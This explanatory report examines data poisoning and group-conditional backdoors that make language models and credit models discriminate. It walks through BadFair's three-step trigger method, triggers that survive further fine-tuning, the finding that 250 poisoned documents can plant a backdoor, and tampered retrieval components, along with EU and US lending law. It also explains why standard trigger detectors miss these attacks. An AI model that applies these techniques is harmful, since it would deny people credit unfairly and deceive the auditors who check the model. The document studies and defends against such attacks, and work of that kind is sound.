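An ordinary contamination attack leaves the model biased all the time, so a lender that compares groups has a chance of noticing. A group-conditional backdoor makes the model treat groups alike on ordinary inputs and differently when a trigger is present. Luo and Shu (2026), in *Anchoring Bias*, write the attacker's aim as two conditions on the gap in accuracy between groups A and B:

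|accuracy for A − accuracy for B| ≈ 0 on ordinary inputs

|accuracy for A − accuracy for B| ≫ 0 on inputs with the trigger

Suppose a language model screens 10,000 loan applications from women and would normally approve 60 percent of them. If 100 of the applications contain a trigger phrase that makes the model refuse them, about 60 women lose loans they would have received, but the approval rate for women falls only to 59.4 percent. An audit that uses test applications without the phrase would find no change.

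Xue, Lou and Zheng (2024), in *BadFair*, built an early attack of this kind on text. Their attacker supplies some of the training data but cannot see the victim's model or influence how the victim trains it. In the main test, the model was RoBERTa, a fairly small language model, and its task was to detect toxic comments. The attacker wanted toxic comments about Jewish people to pass as harmless if they contained the trigger. The attack has three steps:

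1. Add the trigger to some comments about the target group and label them harmless.
2. Add the same trigger to some comments about other groups, but keep their correct labels.
3. Use a surrogate model to search for a trigger that widens the difference between the groups.

The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's label to comments with the trigger, and the resulting gap in accuracy.

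| Method | Target group | Other groups | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor | 98.1% | 97.9% | 0.4 points |
| Step 1 only | 97.6% | 97.4% | 1.5 points |
| Steps 1 and 2 | 79.5% | 24.4% | 25.6 points |
| All three steps | 91.1% | 21.8% | 45.5 points |

With the first step alone, the model learned to associate the trigger with "harmless" for every group. The correctly labeled comments in the second step made its output depend on the group as well.

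The poisoned model was 88.4 percent accurate on comments without the trigger, compared with 89.3 percent for a clean model, and its equal opportunity difference was only slightly higher, at 8.2 points compared with 7.4. Xue and colleagues also ran the subpopulation attack by Jagielski and colleagues, which uses no trigger. It produced an accuracy gap of 75.8 points on ordinary comments, which any audit by group would reveal.

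The attack also worked on tweets, where the target group was women, and on news stories about Asia. Across three tasks and three models, including Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters, the gap ranged from 42.8 to 79.3 points when the trigger was present.

In the main test, about 27,000 training comments, or 15 percent, contained the trigger. With the trigger in about 1,800 comments, or 1 percent, the gap was still 22.6 points.

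Two standard detectors, which try to reconstruct a trigger by examining the model, missed most of the poisoned models. One found six of 50 and the other found nine, although both found at least 45 of 50 models with ordinary backdoors. The detectors look for a trigger that works on every input, but the trigger in this attack works on only one group. When Xue and colleagues changed one detector to search group by group, it classified 14 of 20 models correctly, but a defender would have to know which groups to search.

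The attack suits content moderation better than lending. Somebody who writes an abusive comment can add the trigger to get the comment through. A loan applicant has no reason to add a phrase that leads to a refusal, so the attacker would need help from somebody who handles applications, such as a broker, or would have to choose a phrase that some applicants use anyway.

### When the attacker builds the model

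Two papers from 2026 assume a more powerful attacker, who trains a model and publishes it for others to download. This attacker can poison any share of the data, choose the training method and include strange records that nobody else will see. The assumption is reasonable for a lender that downloads a free model from a stranger, but it makes the results weaker evidence of what a dishonest data supplier could do.

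Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 to write negatively or positively about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. Some attacks used particular words as the trigger. In others the subject itself was the trigger, so any question about it would produce a slanted answer without anyone adding a special word. Poisoned examples made up 5, 33, 50 or 100 percent of the fine-tuning data. Another language model, GPT-5-nano, scored the negativity of the answers from 0 to 1. The unaltered Llama-2 scored 0.13.

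In the most effective attack, GPT-4 was instructed to write negative answers, and Llama-2 learned to give similar answers without the instruction. When the negative passage followed a normal answer in each training example, the average score was 0.48. Attacks that relied on trigger words averaged between 0.17 and 0.22. Attempts to make the model more positive hardly worked, and the best score was 0.10. Das and colleagues suggest that this was because the model was already fairly positive. They also found that the model assigned lower probability to the positive training texts, which made them harder to learn.

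They report that more poison generally made the attacks stronger, but the strongest attack averaged 0.53 when 5 percent of the data was poisoned and 0.48 when all of it was. Since this attack works only through the training examples, a data supplier might be able to carry it out too. The attack did not reduce the model's score on a standard test of general knowledge.

Das and colleagues tried two defences. CROW retrains the model so that its internal activity changes more consistently from layer to layer. It left much of the strongest attack's negativity in place and substantially lowered general-knowledge scores across the attacks. CleanGen runs a trusted second model alongside the suspect one and replaces words to which the suspect model gives a much higher probability than the trusted one does. It worked better and reduced accuracy only slightly, but it requires enough memory for both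 models. The trusted model in these tests was Llama-2 before the attack, and a lender that had such a model could use it instead of the suspect one.

These experiments made models adopt a certain tone about particular subjects, rather than treat social groups differently. If the subject were single men, the bias would appear in every answer about them, and an audit that compared answers about different groups could find it.

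Luo and Shu measured gaps between groups in models that answer questions about pictures. They used images of skin lesions, chest X-rays and photographs of faces, and poisoned 10 percent of the training data. The trigger combined a faint pattern in the picture with added text. In the skin test, the trigger was meant to make the model diagnose melanoma in women without changing its answers for men.

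The backdoor is designed to survive further training by whoever downloads the model, which usually weakens backdoors. When the trigger is present, the model's internal representations of women's pictures move away from their normal positions and form a tight cluster, while those of men's pictures stay where they were. The attacker also imitates a future user by training the model on new clean data, then adjusts the trigger until it works on the changed model, and repeats both steps.

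The table gives the accuracy gap, in percentage points, for a 7-billion-parameter model when the trigger was present. The later figures are ranges across three methods of further training. Luo and Shu adapted BadFair and TrojFair, an older attack on image classifiers, to these models.

| Attack | Skin, at release | Skin, after two rounds of training | X-rays, at release | X-rays, after two rounds of training |
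|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and Shu | 49.2 | 27.6–33.0 | 22.7 | 13.7–15.3 |
| TrojFair | 64.3 | 8.8–10.1 | 34.1 | 1.0–7.7 |
| BadFair | 55.7 | 5.9–7.3 | 32.1 | 1.6–3.6 |

After the further training, the skin model was about 96 percent accurate on ordinary pictures, with a gap below 1.5 points. At release, the gap on ordinary pictures was 8.4 points, so the backdoor was less well hidden. The X-ray model was only 35 percent accurate at release, so few people would have wanted it. On skin pictures from a different population of patients, the gap with the trigger was only about 5 to 12 points.

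Removing 30 percent of the neurons cut the gap from 14.6 to 5.7 points in one test. Filtering out unusual training examples helped less, and the gap grew from 7.7 to 16.1 points as training continued. Mixing old training data into the new, a common way to stop a model from forgetting, left a gap of 71 points on the skin data. Luo and Shu conclude that this practice strengthens the backdoor. They compare the result with gaps of 58 to 69 points for the other training methods, but they report gaps of about 28 to 33 points in their main results, so the size of the effect is unclear.

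### Why 250 documents were enough to plant gibberish

The shares of poisoned data in these experiments would be enormous in pretraining, where 1 percent of the text can mean billions of words. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that an attacker may need far less. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger to the training data.

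With 250 poisoned documents in their training text, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise, but 100 documents were too few for the attack to work. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which was 0.0035 percent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. The attack worked on the largest models even though they saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

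The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in two other tests. In one, a trigger made a model switch from English to German. In the other, a trigger made fine-tuned models comply with harmful requests, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

The trigger result does not show that 250 documents could make a language model discriminate. The trigger had no clean evidence to compete with, because ordinary text contains nothing about what should follow it. A planted link between single men and default would have to compete with the true records of single men. In the ten-lender example, 320 false defaults among 4,000 single men raise their default rate from 20 to 28 percent. Among 400,000 single men, the same 320 would raise it only to 20.08 percent.

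A group-conditional backdoor could avoid this problem by using a rare trigger, but it has to teach the model a more complicated rule, which is to change its answer only when both the trigger and the group are present. BadFair needed correctly labeled examples from other groups to do this. Its experiments varied the share of poisoned comments in a dataset of fixed size, so they cannot show whether the number or the share matters for this kind of bias.

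Souly and colleagues did not establish whether more complex behavior needs more poisoned documents. They also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the safety training that developers do before release. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

### Poisoned documents in a search

An attacker can bias a language model's answers without changing the model, by tampering with the retrieval of documents it uses to answer questions. The search program turns each question into a list of numbers and looks for documents with similar numbers. In *Your RAG is Unfair* (Bagwe, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025), the attacker first publishes a tampered version of the component that converts the questions, and later slips biased documents into the collection. When a question concerns the target group and contains the trigger, the tampered component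 moves the question's numbers closer to those of stereotypes about that group, and the search returns the biased documents.

The researchers compared the share of answers containing words from a list of stereotypes with the share from a clean system. In a writing task with GPT-3.5, the share was 90 percentage points higher for the target group and 7 points higher for other groups. In question answering, it was 75 points higher for the target group and 13 points higher for other groups, and accuracy fell from 79 to 71 percent.

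The bias was only partly hidden. Without the trigger, the writing task still showed a 22-point increase for the target group, which an audit of answers about that group might well detect. An attacker who could add documents but not supply the tampered component achieved 59 points with the trigger and 49 without it, which would make that attack much easier to find.

Rewriting the questions, filtering the data and rejecting text with improbable wording did not help. The increase was 57 to 63 points with these defences and 59 points without them. The main experiment had found an increase of 90 points, so Bagwe and colleagues apparently tested the defences against a weaker version of the attack.

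*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on retrieval, also describes BRRA, an attack that requires little knowledge of the system. It adds plausible but biased documents to the collection the system searches, then turns the system's biased answers into further documents.

Retrieval can also change a model's bias without an attacker, and studies have found both increases and decreases. *No Free Lunch* (2024) reports that retrieval can make language models less fair even when the documents are clean. Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, found less bias with retrieval in tests covering more than 13 types of bias. An auditor who finds biased answers therefore needs to compare them with the same system's answers without the suspect documents.

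### How much carries over to loans

None of these language-model experiments used loan applications or measured approval rates. The direct evidence on lending comes from models that use tabular data, such as those tested on UCI Credit Card and German Credit. Any claim about a language model refusing loans to a chosen group is therefore extrapolated from other tasks.

BadFair requires the smallest leap, because sorting comments into toxic and harmless resembles sorting borrowers into good and bad risks. But its comments mention the target group or a related subject, whereas a loan file may not state the applicant's sex or race. The model would have to infer the group from names, addresses or writing style, which would probably make the backdoor less precise. The results on tone and stereotyped words are further from lending, since a model can write unpleasantly about a group without refusing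 its members. For retrieval, the closest equivalent would be a false policy document telling the model to treat certain applicants as risky, and the experiments did not test whether a model would follow one.

A plain contamination attack might carry over to language models more easily than a backdoor. If a lender wrote out the ten-lender pool as sentences and fine-tuned a language model on them, the sentences would contain the same false pattern as the tables, and learning it would reduce the model's training error just as it does for a model trained on tables. Associations with single men that the language model learned in pretraining could weaken or strengthen the planted link.

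## Has it happened, and who must guard against it?

The attacks described so far are experiments in which researchers poisoned their own models. They show that someone could make a credit model discriminate, but not that anyone has done this to a real lender. FINOS, a foundation through which banks and technology companies develop open-source software, warns in its list of AI risks that poisoning can amplify bias in credit-scoring and loan-approval models. Its entry names no lender that has suffered such an attack.

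A lack of public cases would be weak evidence that nobody poisons models this way. For a case to become public, a lender would have to notice that its model treated a group badly, work out that somebody had planted the pattern, and then disclose it. Proving that the pattern was planted is hard because inherited bias can produce just as wide a gap, as it did at the lender Alcarva studied. The lender might also keep quiet because disclosure could bring lawsuits. Refused applicants can't easily spot the pattern themselves because they see only their own refusals.

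If one affected lender in ten noticed the problem, one in five of those traced it to deliberate poisoning, and one in five of those published the finding, there would be one public report for every 250 attacks. These shares are guesses, but none seems unreasonably low. A lack of public reports is better evidence about attackers who want to discredit an institution, because they want people to find the discrimination.

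### How realistic is the threat?

The best reason to take the threat seriously is that lenders train on data they did not collect. FINOS says false records could arrive unnoticed through credit references, market data and the watchlists used to check customers. It also warns that fraudsters can gradually feed misleading information to models that keep learning from new data without proper validation.

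The difficulty of an attack depends mostly on the attacker's position. An outsider trying to match Chan and Tong's main experiment would need to forge one loan record for every genuine one. In the ten-lender example, the dishonest lender only relabels 320 records in a file it already owns, which takes almost no effort. But that attack requires a shared model, and the attacker must be one of the few members.

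The main argument against the threat is that attackers have easier ways to make money. Someone who can edit a bank's loan records could erase a debt or approve a loan to an accomplice. A lender that poisons a competitor's model has to share the benefit with other lenders, because the refused customers can go anywhere. If it usually wins a tenth of such customers, it takes all the legal risk for a tenth of the business. It could instead advertise to single men or offer them a lower rate.

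Ordinary fraud may contaminate training data unintentionally. PYMNTS's *Banks Are Falling for Deepfake Borrowers* (2026) describes criminals who combine deepfake video, cloned voices and invented job histories into "synthetic borrowers", who pass a lender's checks, receive a loan and disappear. Each successful fraud can leave a record of a default by someone who never existed. Having to take out a loan and default on it is a serious obstacle for a saboteur, but these criminals already do this to make money.

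Suppose a lender has 20,000 loans, 4,000 of them to single men, and a 20 percent default rate in every group. If criminals took out 267 more loans using fake identities of single men and never repaid them, the recorded default rate for single men would rise above 25 percent. At $5,000 a loan, the criminals would also make about $1.3 million.

PYMNTS warns that invented identities could distort credit models, but the distortion need not depend on sex or marital status. Criminals design these fake borrowers to look like ideal customers, so a model might instead learn to give lower scores to unusually tidy applications. That would become discrimination if the criminals kept reusing one kind of persona, or if one group's genuine applications resembled the fake ones. A lender that recognizes the fraud can leave those loans out of the training data.

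Accidental contamination by fraudsters seems more likely than a deliberate campaign by an outsider. The most plausible deliberate attacker is an insider or a business partner who already supplies records.

### Duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets special duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those used to detect fraud, according to *Essential Services Spotlight* by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, such a system is high-risk whatever other functions it has, according to *High Risk AI in Financial Services* by the law firm William Fry.

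A poisoned fraud filter could block single men's applications before the credit model scores them, and the duties for credit scoring might not apply to that filter because of the fraud exception.

Article 10 of the Act requires the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed, to keep track of where the training data came from. The provider must also look for, prevent and correct biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. The data must be representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. These duties apply whether bias was planted or inherited. That is useful because, as *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out, unwanted changes in a model's outputs can have hostile or innocent causes, and a provider may not know which it is facing.

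The European Commission's *Article 15* explicitly covers data poisoning and requires providers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data. If a system keeps learning after release, providers must also address the risk that its biased outputs will shape its later inputs. A lender that had stopped lending to single men would face this risk.

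Article 15 requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties". This clearly covers a stranger who breaks into a database, but it is unclear whether it covers a member of a lending pool, who has permission to supply records but not to falsify them. The sentence on data poisoning does not repeat the phrase, which favors a broad reading. The Act also requires only an "appropriate" level of robustness and leaves the Commission to encourage benchmarks for measuring it (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). The article does not specify how many false records a model must withstand.

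None of these duties binds lenders yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for credit scoring and the Act's other listed uses, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. From that date, a lender must also assess a credit-scoring system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, a duty described in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the Act.

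Systems already in use on that date stay exempt until their design changes significantly, although those for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. It is unclear whether retraining the same kind of model on new data counts as a change of design. If it does not, a private lender could start using a model in November 2027 and retrain it on poisoned data for years without coming under Article 15.

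### Duties in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending on grounds that include race, sex and marital status. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B, which forbids lenders from using sex or marital status to score applicants. A lender whose poisoned model used either of these directly would break this rule, no matter who poisoned the data.

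A model that learned the link through addresses and spending habits is a harder case. For decades, under Regulation B's "effects test", a neutral practice could be illegal if it harmed a protected group without sufficient justification, even if the lender meant no harm. Lawyers call this disparate impact liability. The CFPB removed the test in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026. Its summary in *12 CFR Part 1002* states that the Act does not recognize disparate impact liability. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), neutral criteria now violate the Act only if they work as proxies for a protected characteristic and the lender applies them with discriminatory intent.

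The Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and state laws still allow claims based on effects, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). The CFPB's change therefore matters most for credit cards, car loans and personal loans. The Fair Housing Act prohibits discrimination based on sex but not marital status, so it would only partly protect single men.

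| How the poisoned model disadvantages single men | Type of loan | Position under federal law |
|---|---|---|
| It uses sex or marital status | Any | Regulation B forbids it |
| It uses neutral features that stand in for them | Credit card, car or personal loan | Illegal only if the lender intended to discriminate |
| It uses neutral features that stand in for them | Mortgage | The same under Regulation B, but a claim based on sex may be possible under the Fair Housing Act |

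Courts could still overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations sued in Washington in May 2026, arguing that the statute itself permits disparate impact claims. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, they did not ask the court to suspend the rule, and written arguments run until January 12, 2027. The publication expects the case to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the CFPB may well win there. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group filed a second suit on October 29.

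Data suppliers have duties under a different law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act. A company that reports on borrowers to a credit bureau must not send information that it knows, or has reasonable cause to believe, is inaccurate. The bureau must follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible, and consumers can dispute errors. These duties are poorly suited to poisoned training data. A lender that sends anonymous records to a shared training server may not be reporting to a credit bureau. A person whose training record falsely shows a default would still see a correct credit report, and if the borrower is invented, there is no consumer to dispute the record.

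Bank regulators also publish guidance on managing the risks of models, and they replaced it in April 2026. The new version covers testing, monitoring and products bought from vendors. However, *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), states that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that regulators will not criticize a bank for ignoring it. The bulletin and the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) both say the guidance is meant mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets.

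The guidance covers statistical credit models but excludes generative AI, so it would not apply to a language model that a bank used to assess applications. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. Its bulletin does not mention data poisoning, though the regulators plan to ask for comments on banks' use of AI.

### Who answers when a third party poisoned the model?

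Suppose a data supplier plants a link between single men and default, and neither the lender nor the company that built its model knows. The lender then discriminates without intending to, and the new version of the US Regulation B contains no obvious way to combine the supplier's intent with the lender's decisions. Someone refused a credit card or personal loan might therefore have no federal discrimination claim against the supplier or the lender, unless the model used a protected characteristic directly.

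The answer might change if the lender discovered the planted link and kept using the model, because it would then know that it was harming single men. In constitutional cases, however, the Supreme Court has held since 1979 that knowing a policy will harm a group differs from adopting it for that purpose. It is unsettled whether courts would apply that distinction to such a lender. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* also says it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the law.

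This gives American lenders an awkward incentive not to test their models, because a test may reveal something that somebody could use against the lender. Lenders can still choose to test, and the CFPB lists self-testing and self-correction among the topics Regulation B covers.

European law puts more of the burden on the lender. EU directives on equal treatment ban indirect discrimination by sex or race in access to services, and the claimant does not have to prove intent. The lender can defend a practice as an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim, but that would be difficult if the practice relied on a false pattern in the data. The directives do not cover marital status, so protection against that kind of discrimination depends on national law.

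The AI Act adds duties for providers and users of credit-scoring systems from December 2027. Article 15 requires appropriate measures rather than perfect protection, so a provider might comply and still end up with a poisoned model. An applicant refused credit by such a model would struggle to get compensation from the software company through product liability. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software in products sold from December 9, 2026, but discrimination alone does not trigger liability under it.

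The supplier's legal position is also uncertain. Under the 2026 amendments, a provider and any company that supplies it with "tools, services, components, or processes" must set out in writing what information and assistance the provider needs, and breaching this duty can lead to a fine. The list does not mention datasets. A regular data feed could count as a service, but a file the provider bought once fits less easily. In either jurisdiction, the lender could sue a dishonest supplier for fraud or breach of contract if it could prove which supplier sent the false records.

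### Testing without knowing who belongs to which group

American lenders can rarely compare groups directly, because Regulation B generally forbids them to ask about race or sex outside mortgages and some business loans. They may ask as part of a self-test, a voluntary study of whether the lender is obeying the law, and the results can stay confidential if the lender corrects any problems it finds. But this exception covers only studies that create new information, such as a survey of applicants, so rerunning the model on existing loan files would not qualify.

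Lenders and regulators often get around the lack of data by guessing, for example by estimating race from surnames and neighborhoods. Wrong guesses make a gap look smaller. Take the invented lender described at the start, which approves 80 percent of group A and 56 percent of an equally large group B. If it guesses each person's group correctly 80 percent of the time, its measured approval rates are

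(0.8 × 80) + (0.2 × 56) = 75.2 percent for A

(0.8 × 56) + (0.2 × 80) = 60.8 percent for B

The measured gap is 14 percentage points instead of 24. The measured disparate impact ratio is 0.81 instead of 0.70, so the lender appears to pass the four-fifths rule when it fails.

Outsiders will also have less information about small-business lending. According to the CFPB, a May 2026 rule dropped prices, reasons for refusal, and detailed categories of race and ethnicity from the data that lenders must report. Without the reasons for refusal, outsiders would find it harder to see that a model had started turning away one group for something unrelated to its finances.

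The European Union restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion and health. Sex and marital status don't count as sensitive, so a European lender could test for bias against single men under ordinary privacy law. The 2026 amendments already let providers and users of AI systems process data on ethnicity to find and correct bias, but only if no other data, including synthetic data, would work. They must also keep other parties from accessing the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

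These conditions protect borrowers but make poisoning harder to investigate. Ten lenders could not simply pool their customers' ethnicity data to check a shared model. A lender that deleted the data after one successful repair would have to collect it again to check the next batch of records. The conditions also complicate defences such as RFC and FR-Train, which need data on each person's group every time the model trains.

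### What official and industry guidance recommends

The NIST taxonomy of attacks on AI systems calls targeted poisoning very hard to defend against. To reduce the risk, it recommends controlling who can change the training data, cleaning and validating the data, and keeping verifiable records of where a dataset came from and whether anyone has altered it. NIST's advice is voluntary, but a European provider could use it to help decide which measures are "appropriate" under Article 15.

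Access controls and integrity checks work much better against an intruder than against a dishonest partner, whose false file arrives through the proper channel with a valid signature. The FINOS entry covers that problem more fully, because it treats outside data and continuous learning as risks in themselves. A lender should therefore hold back each new delivery until it has compared the supplier's default rates for each group with its own repayment records. It could also require suppliers by contract to keep the original evidence for each label, such as the payment history behind a recorded default, and to produce it on request. A supplier that had relabelled 320 borrowers would then also have to forge their payment histories.
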